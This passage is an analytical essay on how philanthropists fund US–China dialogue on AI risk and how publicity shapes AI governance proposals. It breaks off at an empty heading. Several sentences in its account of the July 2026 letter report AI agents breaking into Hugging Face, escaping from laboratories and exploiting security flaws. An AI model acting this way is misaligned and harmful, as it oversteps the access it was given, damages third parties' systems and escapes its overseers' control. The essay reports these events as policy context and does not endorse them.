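US–China dialogue is a very neglected cause. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that philanthropists spend only $1 million to $4 million a year on backchannel diplomacy involving the US, so a $200,000 grant would raise the total by 5% to 20%. The AI governance team described in Coefficient Giving's recruitment notice *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* gave out more than $140 million in 2025, a total that the same $200,000 would have raised by about 0.14%.

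Donors may have a good reason to neglect a field, though. Some have concluded that private money can't change relations between Washington and Beijing, a view that Founders Pledge calls reasonable but does not share. The tractability term should settle the disagreement, but it is the one funders know least about. If tractability is low enough, it would cancel any advantage from neglect.

Funders compare long shots with safer projects by calculating expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. A 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so by this measure it beats a certainty of saving 50. Coefficient Giving looks for grantmakers who are comfortable thinking this way. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* allows for "hits-based bets", grants that may well fail but would help many more people if they succeeded.

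Venture capitalists reason similarly when they back twenty companies hoping that one will pay for the rest. But they usually find out within a decade or so which one did, while a funder of dialogue may never find out whether it helped.

### Founders Pledge's case for dialogue

Founders Pledge explained its reasons in a detailed report by Christian Ruhl, who then led its work on catastrophic risks. By the time of the report, the grants it had made or recommended included $100,000 for a US–China dialogue organised by Carnegie China and $100,000 for one on AI organised by the Brookings Institution. It had also supported two other projects, with €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks run by the convening group INHR and a Chinese arms control association, and $200,000 for talks on nuclear weapons organised by Pacific Forum and a Chinese partner. Two much larger grants, one to the Carnegie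 Endowment and one for a RAND project on space, went partly to talks that included Russia.

According to Founders Pledge, a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, which covers a venue for about a week and briefings before and after. Ruhl defends business-class flights, good hotels and subsidised drinks as ways to attract senior people and get them talking. A cheap dialogue that nobody important attends would be poor value, but this argument also makes it hard to count a high price against a proposal.

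Ruhl sets out seven theories of change for dialogue, a term for explanations of how a grant leads to the result the funder wants. He complains that people often defend dialogue with vague phrases about building trust instead.

| Theory of change | How it would work | Support that Ruhl offers |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information and building trust | Participants learn what the rival intends and brief their own governments, which then have less reason to assume the worst | Soviet fears of a secret American biological weapons programme, as a case where more contact might have helped |
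| Solving problems for diplomats | Outside experts do technical work that officials lack the time or knowledge to do | The black boxes that Pugwash scientists proposed for the test ban |
| Developing experts | Participants later advise governments or join them | Western governments' shortage of AI specialists |
| Supporting official talks | Unofficial talks test ideas for official ones, or grow into them | Private Israeli–Palestinian workshops before the Oslo Accords |
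| Hedging against political change | Contacts continue when a new administration loses interest | An imagined president who loses an election |
| Raising an issue's profile | Participants put a neglected danger before policymakers in several countries at once | Soviet scientists' access to their leaders |
| Providing a channel in a crisis | Participants who know each other pass on warnings | A Chinese warning to the US in 2020 |

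Only two of these, solving problems for diplomats and supporting official talks, lead at all directly to an agreement. The others could reduce danger even if the two governments never signed anything, so a donor who thinks Plan A is hopeless could still support dialogue like Brookings's.

Ruhl thinks the strongest theory is that dialogues raise an issue's profile. A foreign donor who wants to influence AI policy in Washington can pay for research, roundtables and op-eds. In China, the law may forbid such spending, officials may see it as a foreign influence operation, and the donor may not understand how policy gets made. A dialogue puts an idea directly before eminent scientists and former officials from both countries, who can carry it to their governments with less distortion. Ruhl argues that this costs no more than comparable advocacy in one country.

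This is a good reason to expect dialogue to win attention, but attention may not lead to restraint. An official who learns that AI could be enormously powerful may decide to build it first. Founders Pledge replies that both governments already know what AI can do for them. It adds that a government unsure of its rival's progress tends to prepare for the worst case, so more information should usually slow the race. This is plausible when the rival turns out to be behind or more cautious than expected, but learning that the rival is ahead could speed up the race.

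Ruhl says funders should care about a dialogue's subject, because meeting for its own sake isn't enough. They should also check that the organisers can attract influential people and have a plan for policy transfer, the passage of ideas from an unofficial dialogue to government policymakers. He advises against funding dialogues "completely disconnected from policymaking processes". Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, a summary of his report, repeats that advice and recommends organisers who can work with both Democrats and Republicans.

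### Where the money went in 2025

Founders Pledge seems to have followed much of this advice. In 2024 it gave $429,000 to help set up a forum at the US National Academy of Sciences where policymakers and dialogue organisers could share information. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, current and former policymakers had told Ruhl and his colleagues that the many separate dialogues were poorly coordinated and hard to follow.

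The next year its fund granted about $1.68 million to ten projects, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025). Roughly $930,000 went to diplomatic channels, but only $390,000 of this was for talks about AI with China. INHR received $200,000. The Institute for Security and Technology received $140,000 to plan talks on superintelligence that would appeal to the Trump administration, and a further $50,000 helped Brookings and the more conservative Hoover Institution brief American officials. A $250,000 dialogue on AI governance, run by the Center for a New American Security, brought together experts from the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but not China.

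These sums are small by the standards of AI companies or governments, but large for this field. If the estimate of $1 million to $4 million a year is right, Founders Pledge's diplomatic grants alone made up between a quarter and nearly all of the field's funding. One funder's opinion of what works could therefore decide which dialogues survive.

The fund was not short of money either. It took in $8.25 million in 2025, almost five times what it granted, and held about $7.5 million that December. The gap was partly due to timing, since donations were strong late in the year and the fund expected to spend most of the balance over the following quarters. It put more than $1 million into frontier AI projects over the next six months, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Coefficient Giving likewise says its biggest constraint is people,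 not funding. Funders probably have more trouble finding an organiser with good contacts in both capitals than paying for a meeting.

### How would a funder know it was wrong?

Ruhl writes that his report "only partly validates" its theories, and he doesn't claim to have proved that dialogues work. He also leaves open how many dialogues are enough and how to hold grantees to account over several years.

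Ruhl cites one attempt to measure the effect of unofficial talks, a study of conflict mediation by the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt. Official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompanied it. Ruhl rightly treats this as weak evidence. Organisers may pick the disputes that are easiest to settle, and governments that badly want peace may welcome every kind of talks. Either would produce the correlation even if the unofficial talks did nothing. Most of the conflicts were also very different from a competition over technology between two great powers.

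Ruhl's most impressive example is from 2020, when elements of the Chinese military reportedly feared that the US was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker told him that Chinese officials conveyed this fear through unofficial dialogues, that it reached the Pentagon, and that American military leaders then called their counterparts to reassure them. If so, a few meetings may have helped to calm a dangerous situation. But this account of the dialogues' role comes from one interview, and American intelligence had reportedly noticed the same fear, so the Pentagon might have called anyway.

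China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) offers an outside view. The essay, which was recognised in a contest, maintains that research cooperation on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration while policy cooperation broke down. A hedge against political change should produce contacts that survive a political freeze. The essay gives less support to the expectation that research contacts improve policy, since the two moved in opposite directions. It also doesn't evaluate particular grants, and meetings can multiply simply because funders pay for more of them.

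Stronger evidence would be very hard to get. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a session costs $200,000 and an AI agreement would be worth $10 billion to the world.

| The session raises the chance of an agreement by | Expected benefit | Compared with its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | Five times as much |
| 1 in 50,000 | $200,000 | The same |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | Half as much |

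The session is well worth funding if its chance of producing an agreement is 1 in 10,000 and a waste of money if the chance is 1 in 100,000, but no available evidence can show which figure is right. Suppose a funder considers the two equally likely, treats each session as an independent chance, and spends $20 million on 100 sessions without getting an agreement. That outcome had a 99.0% chance if the true figure was 1 in 10,000 and a 99.9% chance if it was 1 in 100,000, so the funder should lower its confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to 49.8%. The expected benefit of one more session falls from $550,000 to about $548,000.

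Even after 10,000 failed sessions in a row, costing $2 billion in total, the next session would have an expected benefit of about $360,000. A funder who reasoned this way and considered only whether the sessions had produced an agreement would never have a practical reason to stop.

Higher stakes make the problem worse. Someone who thinks an agreement could prevent human extinction would value it at far more than $10 billion. If they value it at $10 trillion, the session only has to raise the chance of success by 1 in 50 million to break even, and nobody can estimate a change that small.

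Acting on a small chance can be reasonable, as when homeowners insure against fires that few of them will ever have. But insurers can count fires and set their prices accordingly, whereas a funder of dialogue has to guess the odds. The funder could learn more from intermediate results, such as whether officials read the briefings or a government took up a proposal. Ruhl's advice is better than the arithmetic alone because his insistence on policy transfer directs funders towards such results.

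Founders Pledge responded to a disappointing year much as one would expect from the illustration. Its 2025 report says that some observers had expected the new administration to favour arms control treaties and international cooperation, and that events forced a rethink. The fund tried new tactics and moved into more regions, but it kept its main aim of reducing competition between great powers. It also concluded that the task now included building "new systems of global governance". That may have been the right decision, since a bad year is weak evidence against a bet on a rare success.

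### Who else pays?

American foundations were funding US–China dialogue well before AI risk attracted much money. The Ford Foundation paid for security talks between Chinese and American experts in 2010, and it later supported unofficial talks on the wider relationship. Effective altruist funders seem mainly to have added new subjects, such as loss of control over AI, to this existing kind of diplomacy.

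Some newer money also comes from outside the movement. The Packard Foundation, a large funder based in California, made two grants to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from China and the West (*SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*). The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that grew out of the research group FAR.AI, organises the dialogues (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). Open Philanthropy also gave the Forum more than $1 million for its AI policy work, which may cover more than the dialogues.

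Coefficient Giving's 2026 recruitment round also sought a specialist to support Chinese contributions to AI safety and "useful cooperation between China and the West", and named the International Dialogues as one route. The funder has also paid for research by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy. Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2022)* and Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* describe the two grants.

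| Purpose | Funder | Date | Recipient or project | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Ford Foundation | August 2010 | US–China talks on security and defence | $70,000 |
| Dialogue | Ford Foundation | September 2019 | Brookings, talks on the US–China relationship | $270,000 |
| Dialogue and research | Ford Foundation | August 2021 | Talks on critical issues in US–China relations | $209,000 |
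| Dialogue | Founders Pledge, as adviser | September 2023 | Pacific Forum, US–China nuclear talks | $200,000 |
| Dialogue and policy work | Founders Pledge and other donors | Project began December 2024 | Carnegie Endowment, US–China competition in AI | $300,000 |
| Dialogue | Packard Foundation | 2025 and 2026 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | $450,000 |
| AI policy work | Open Philanthropy | Undated | Safe AI Forum | $1,167,513 |
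| Research | Open Philanthropy | March 2022 | Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan's project | $597,717 |
| Research | Open Philanthropy | April 2025 | Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan's project | $443,732 |
| Arms control training | Founders Pledge | 2025 | Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 |

None of these grants was for drafting an AI treaty or campaigning for one. The grant to the Arms Control Negotiation Academy comes closest, since it adds advanced AI to the training of people who may negotiate future agreements. Coefficient Giving also funds work on verification, which the detailed treaty plans would need. But governments could use verification for much smaller agreements, and a negotiator who learns about AI may well conclude that a cap on AI training is impractical.

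Groups that campaign for limits, such as MIRI and PauseAI, have their own donors, so the sums in the table don't indicate how much money treaty advocacy receives. They do show that funding talks between Americans and Chinese is different from funding calls for a pause. A funder may hope that talks will eventually lead to a pause, and dialogue grants may help support people who also write ambitious proposals. Even so, dialogue funding explains the persistence of modest measures much better than it explains plans like MIRI's.

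### The same funders also pay for competition

Philanthropists also fund work on keeping China behind, which suggests that they don't simply reward optimism about cooperation. According to ChinaTalk, Coefficient Giving "created" the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. CSET's founding grant in 2019 was $55 million, many times the total in the table. CSET researchers recommended controls on chipmaking equipment before the US imposed sweeping restrictions on China in October 2022.

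Founders Pledge also lists among its successes the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab's work on how leading Chinese laboratories evade American chip controls. The Ford Foundation has given Brookings $1.2 million since 2021 to develop American responses to Chinese actions that threaten US interests, and another $1.03 million in April 2025 for broader work on policy towards China. Each grant is several times what it gave Brookings for dialogue in 2019.

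Like Amodei, a funder can favour both chip controls and cooperation with China without contradicting itself. Coefficient Giving's security grants, for example, help protect model weights from theft, which would preserve an American lead. The same programme also includes security for the tools that would verify an international agreement.

Chinese participants, though, could reasonably question a dialogue whose sponsor also pays for research that strengthens the chip controls Beijing opposes. Ruhl suggests using funders from neutral countries, or several funders together, to reduce suspicion of foreign influence. That might help with appearances, but the policies would still conflict.

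Sheehan's grants are further evidence that funders don't require grantees to be enthusiastic about a grand agreement. Open Philanthropy awarded his project just over $1 million in total, with the second grant coming three years after the first. In May 2026 he told ChinaTalk that he had "very low expectations" of a bargain in which each country holds back if the other does. He wanted the effort to go into technical conversations about testing models for dangerous abilities.

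## What does publicity reward?

Funders can rarely tell whether a dialogue has brought an agreement closer, but they can easily count newspaper articles and signatures. An organisation that wants a treaty can collect many of both without changing any government's position. If publicity also attracts donors, ambitious proposals could keep appearing no matter how often the US and Chinese governments reject them.

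### How think tanks and campaigns measure success

Think tanks can rarely prove that they changed a policy, because many other people were usually trying to change it too. So they tell donors how often journalists quoted their staff, researchers cited their reports and legislators asked them to testify. Campaigns also count signatures and advertise their famous signatories. Donald Abelson, a political scientist who studies think tanks, has warned against mistaking such visibility for influence.

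The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from autumn 2025, opens with the number of signatures on the institute's latest statement. It then lists well-known signatories and outlets that covered the story, from the Associated Press to the Washington Post. The item mentions no government response. The Safe AI Forum likewise writes that its dialogues between scientists have "garnered global attention" and directs visitors to the press coverage.

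Other organisations give less prominence to headlines. In its 2025 annual report, GovAI, an AI policy research institute, thanks its donors and highlights the cohorts it hosted in Washington and London.

A bold plan does better on most of these measures than a technical annex. "Ban superintelligence" fits in a headline, and an actor or a retired admiral can sign it without knowing how a chip works. An annex takes pages to explain how to tell whether a chip is training a model, and few people outside the field can judge it. Other researchers may cite the annex more, and a negotiator would certainly need it more, but those rewards come late.

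Daniel Drezner of Tufts University gives a broader explanation in *The Ideas Industry* (2017). He contrasts public intellectuals, who criticize many ideas, with thought leaders, who promote one big idea. In his account, rich donors, political polarization and falling trust in experts have helped thought leaders. A thought leader can promote a single treaty to save humanity, while explaining how inspectors might be fooled is work for a critic. But Drezner was writing about American public debate in general, and AI treaties might be an exception.

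### The scientists' statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the longest-running of three recent public efforts. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who are based in the West, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who are based in China, started them in 2023. Participants meet for a few days and then publish a joint statement. The requests below come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks from AI*, except the London ones, which come from Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

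| Meeting | Date | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or enable weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks |
| Venice | September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees for advanced AI and research into verification |
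| Shanghai | July 2025 | Verifiable red lines for AI behaviour, with an international body to coordinate standards |
| London | April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Beijing request was ambitious because it would stop both countries from building some kinds of AI, while the London request was modest. The London signatories warned that within a year, people with little technical skill would have some of a state's cyberattack capabilities. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) dates the meeting to 17–19 April, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos, which may explain the choice of subject. If the organisers had mainly wanted headlines, they would have had little reason to move from banning power-seeking machines to preventing misuse.

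The statements get their value from being signed by both Chinese and Western figures. Signatories of the Beijing statement included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research, alongside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

The Financial Times reported the Beijing red lines, and the New York Times reported the Venice statement. Some of the other coverage was less independent. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* called the Venice consensus the most substantive so far, and the Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, had co-hosted the meeting.

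After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. This is the organisers' own account, and expressing enthusiasm in a private meeting doesn't commit officials to anything. The participants also met Chinese officials in Shanghai. IDAIS describes no comparable meeting with American officials.

### The superintelligence statement

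The Future of Life Institute launched a one-sentence, 30-word statement on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. It does not specify who would enforce the ban, or mention the United States or China.

The list of signatories attracted the press coverage. It included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, the musician will.i.am and a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, also signed. More than 700 people had signed at launch. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), an Agence France-Presse story, both mentioned famous signatories in their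 headlines.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* had about 65,000 signatures by the time of the institute's newsletter, around the end of the month it was launched. By the following July it had 71,390, including 5,000 from a separate petition, so roughly nine in ten signatures came in the first days or weeks. An organisation that uses signatures to show its progress will therefore soon need a new statement.

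The institute published a poll on the same day. According to its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not support the status quo, which could include people who only want somewhat stricter rules. The 95% figure is more quotable, but the 64% figure is a better measure of support for the statement.

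Signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Tegmark said experts wanted to ban superintelligence. In the same press release, Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

The US government continued to oppose global control of AI. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, restated this position at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where the US and China both signed a declaration with no binding commitments. Companies had not been much more responsive. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley did not heed the institute's 2023 call for a pause.

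### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a much more cautious letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, in case anyone needs them, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The request is modest by the standard used here, though an ambitious agreement would need the same tools.

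Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face.

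At launch, 1,134 people had signed the open letter, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.

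The letter had to moderate its claims to attract these people. As thezvi explains, each stronger claim would have lost it some signatures. Its drafters therefore wrote of "pacing" AI where campaigners would say "pause", and did not mention extinction. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that this was "softpedaling". He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either the agents already escaping from laboratories or a future AI that replaces humanity. Thezvi agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous, but thinks the drafters were right.

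The ambiguity let people with very different views sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who posts as viemccoy also signed, but opposed any stop.

The Washington press and the business press both covered the letter. Fortune (2026) called it striking for an industry under enormous commercial pressure. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* noted that the Trump administration had argued against international AI governance, but might be softening as models began to exploit real security flaws. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, linked the letter to his proposal for an AI kill switch. Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need for pacing. Neither article reports a formal reply from the White House, and the September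 agreement with China included no tools for slowing AI down.

### Do proposals cluster around summits?

A meeting between Trump and Xi gives editors a reason to print an article about US–China cooperation, so proposals might cluster in the weeks beforehand. The table lists examples, with dates, from before the two summits of 2026.

| Date | Proposal | Time before the summit | Type | Other likely prompts |
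|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–19 April | IDAIS London meeting | About three and a half weeks before Beijing | Modest | Mythos |
| 8 May | MacCarthy and Schonander | Five days before Beijing | Modest | Mythos |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" | Eight weeks before Washington | Modest | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay | Eleven days before Washington | Near the line | Agents' attacks, and AI that helps build its successors |
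| 21 September | Declaration by the EU, Singapore and 19 other countries | Two days before Washington | Modest | The UN General Assembly |

The clearest sign of clustering comes from May. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), written for the summit, called for talks that would not negotiate specific outcomes. It described a "growing chorus" of similar calls and named seven other writers, including the former diplomat David Meale, who wanted AI governance to be "a defining issue for the summit".

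The evidence from September is less clear. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control and international oversight* mentions the coming Trump–Xi meeting, but leaders issued their declaration on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly, which meets every September anyway. Amodei also had his own reasons for writing when he did.

A proposal published near a summit was not necessarily timed for it. The superintelligence statement appeared eight days before Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, yet its press release mentions neither that meeting nor China. Testing whether proposals cluster around summits would require a complete list of them, including those published in weeks without a summit, and nobody seems to have made one. The available examples suggest that modest proposals are openly timed for summits, but there is little sign that ambitious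 ones are. Plan A, for example, appeared in July, two months from either meeting.

Other meetings attract proposals too. The first IDAIS statement came out the day before the Bletchley summit, and the 2025 signing took place on the sidelines of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to aisafetychina's *Special Edition*. In December 2026, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, with US and Chinese support.

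### Did ambitious proposals get more coverage?

There is too little evidence to say whether ambitious proposals get more publicity. The Associated Press, Fox and the Guardian covered the ambitious superintelligence statement, while Bloomberg, NBC News and Fortune covered the modest "Pacing the Frontier" letter. These lists don't show how many articles each received, how long the articles were or who read them. The two efforts also differed in their signatories, so even an exact count could not isolate the effect of ambition.

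The comparison suggests that a modest request can attract wide attention if surprising people make it. Company scientists asking for a brake made news for the same reason that Bannon and Rice did when they signed the same statement. MacCarthy and Schonander had no such signatories.

Headlines also made the July letter sound bolder than it was. Axios wrote of growing momentum for a "safety slowdown", although the signatories had asked only for the ability to slow down later. Thezvi complained that many opponents ignored the same distinction. Even when drafters moderate a request to attract signatures, journalists have reason to make it sound bolder to attract readers.

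### Publicity as a method

Many campaigners would say they expect to succeed through publicity. The Future of Life Institute writes that its superintelligence statement aims "to create common knowledge" of opposition to a rush to superintelligence. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Worried engineers may keep quiet because each thinks the others are unconcerned. A public list of signatories shows them all at once that others share their worry. This matters most in situations like the stag hunt, where people do best by cooperating, but only if the others cooperate too.

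The July letter seems to have worked this way among people who follow AI closely. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that he was glad about the consensus across labs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, revised his forecasts and became noticeably more optimistic, partly because of the letter.

Joint statements can do something similar between countries. Americans who oppose restraint often argue that China will never care about losing control of AI. In reply, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) points to Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, who help lead China's AI safety institute and have expressed concern about AI's dangers. All three have also signed IDAIS statements. Their signatures show that some influential Chinese scientists are concerned, though not that Xi is.

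Public warnings have also affected governments. According to The Straits Times, the September declaration by the EU, Singapore and 19 other countries cited warnings from scientists and executives, and called for states to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency ITU, holds that statements from unofficial dialogues, such as those in Ditchley and Beijing, informed later official talks. But the US and China did not join the September declaration, and their first official talks after the Beijing statement, held in Geneva, were unsuccessful.

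### What public demands can cost

Publicity can also make a compromise harder, because a leader who gives in to a public demand looks weak. During the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev publicly demanded that the US remove its missiles from Turkey. President Kennedy would not agree in public, but his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would be gone within months if Moscow kept the deal secret. The US had removed them by the following April.

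Unofficial talks have the same problem on a smaller scale. Founders Pledge reports that Chinese participants often read prepared statements in formal sessions and speak more candidly in side conversations. A joint text can contain only what everyone is willing to defend in public at home. If organisers need a joint text after every meeting to satisfy donors, they may spend time on wording instead of learning where the other side might make concessions.

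The events of September 2026 provide a small test of whether publicity prevents agreement. On the 15th, reporters asked China's foreign ministry about warnings from the American AI industry. *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that AI must not get out of control and that the United Nations should play the main role in governing it. Washington had already rejected that role for the UN, so both governments kept to their usual positions in public. Yet ten days later they had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, so the publicity did not prevent a modest agreement. It might do more harm in negotiations over training limits.

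This drawback also depends on who is speaking. The organisers of IDAIS meet officials, so they have more to lose than a campaigner who has no access to officials and therefore no private negotiation to spoil.

### An incentive is not a motive

The July letter drew accusations of bad faith. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the company leaders who signed, "They could just stop." Others suspected that large laboratories wanted rules that would keep smaller rivals out. The Next Web fairly calls this "a charge, not a proven motive". The signatories say they haven't stopped because a company that slows down alone will lose to the others. That explanation is at least consistent with their request.

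People who seek publicity can benefit from it and still be sincere. Doctors earn money by treating patients, and most still want the patients to recover. Many laboratory employees own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Some signatories also gave up the personal rewards of publicity by signing anonymously, though they still added to the number of signatures. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the launch-day list, includes 267 anonymous signatories, almost a quarter of the total.

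Publicity could favour ambitious proposals even if every author were sincere. As an invented example, suppose 100 people each publish the plan they think best, and 20 of the plans are ambitious. If journalists cover half of the ambitious plans and one in twenty of the modest ones, readers will hear about ten ambitious plans and four modest ones. A donor who finds authors through the news will then mostly find people with ambitious plans, and those who get funded can afford to write again.

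## How much do proposers learn about what governments want?

Proposers who reach the public through the news may never hear what officials think of their plans. Unofficial talks should help, because they bring Americans together with Chinese experts who have some idea of what Beijing would accept. According to Kimmel, Concordia AI counts twelve such dialogues on AI between China and the West. But a proposer learns what the Chinese government wants only if a Chinese participant knows it and is free to say it, and the Americans understand it correctly. The information must also reach someone in office to affect policy.

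### Who comes to the table

Organisers look for people who want a dialogue to succeed. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises them to choose participants who will "engage constructively", for instance because they are keen to work with others on safety. This probably makes for better conversations, but it also means that a Chinese official who thinks AI safety is an American trick is less likely to attend, though a treaty might need that official's consent. An American who meets thirty worried Chinese scientists learns that some scientists in China are worried, but not how many people in the ministries agree with them.

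Christian Ruhl writes in a Founders Pledge report that Chinese participants inevitably attend only with the Communist Party's permission. That permission is itself a clue to what the government wants, since it would presumably keep its experts at home if it wanted to avoid a subject. Ruhl suggests other clues, such as how senior the delegates are and whether other delegates treat a safety-minded scientist with respect.

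A government may also send people mainly to listen. One person told Ruhl that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. An American participant in talks on AI and biology didn't mind this, because he wanted Beijing to hear what he said and thought an intelligence report would get there faster. Such reports may help China understand American views, but the Americans don't learn from them what China wants.

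### In session and at the bar

Founders Pledge suggests that Chinese participants may read prepared statements in formal sessions because they need to "tick the box" of having stated the official line. They may speak more freely at dinner or in the bar because those conversations are harder to monitor. Nearly every organiser and participant Ruhl interviewed stressed the value of meeting in person.

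A candid remark can still be hard to interpret. Officials sometimes ask a participant to float an idea informally, as a "trial balloon", so that nobody loses face if the other side dislikes it. This works because the government can deny any connection with the idea, but it also leaves the listener unsure where the idea came from. If a Chinese professor calls an inspection plan "interesting" over drinks, he may be passing on a ministry's view, giving his own, or just being polite.

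Participants also have good reasons to avoid some subjects. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* lists subjects that experts can discuss without giving away sensitive information, including "red lines" for AI and institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is sensible advice, but two experts following it could design an inspection agency without discussing how many chips their countries have or whether either government would admit inspectors.

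### Fifteen years of nuclear talks

The AI dialogues are too recent to show how reliably such talks convey a government's position, but similar talks on nuclear weapons have a longer record. Roberts (2020) reports in *Taking Stock* that American and Chinese experts met 22 times between 2004 and 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Pentagon spent about $5 million on the meetings, which attracted the kind of people funders of AI dialogues hope for. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who contributed to the volume, writes that attendance in Beijing grew from 29 to more than 80. China's nuclear missile force sent observers from 2009 and later gave presentations.

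The US–China nuclear dialogues took years to become useful. Santoro (2022), head of Pacific Forum, which helped run the talks, recalls in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that the Chinese side began with "pre-cooked talking points". The two sides then found they were using the same words differently. Chinese experts avoided saying "deterrence" because it suggested blackmail to them. Americans generally used "strategic stability" to mean preventing nuclear crises and arms races, while the Chinese applied it to the whole of foreign policy.

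AI terms can be similarly ambiguous. Kimmel notes that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. An American who hears only the first meaning will overestimate how much the two governments agree.

The Chinese experts were clear, though, on the most important question. According to Santoro, they said that China was not ready for arms control and that secrecy protected its small arsenal, and they resisted American calls for official talks. The Americans kept trying. After Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands, California, in 2013, Chinese experts indicated that Beijing might soon be ready, and several said they would recommend official talks to their government.

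The Chinese participants may well have recommended official talks, but Beijing kept refusing. In 2019 the Pentagon stopped paying for the dialogue, frustrated by the refusal and by falling Chinese participation. An American who had predicted official talks in 2013 could have cited several well-connected Chinese sources and still been wrong. Those sources had said what they would recommend, which is weak evidence of what their government would decide.

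Santoro thinks nobody can know whether the meetings brought official talks closer or were just "talk shops". In Roberts' volume, Yao calls them "successful and fruitful" because participants came to understand each other better. The two judgements are compatible because the Americans wanted the dialogue to lead to official talks, while the Chinese participants valued it for its own sake.

### From the dialogue to the ministry and back

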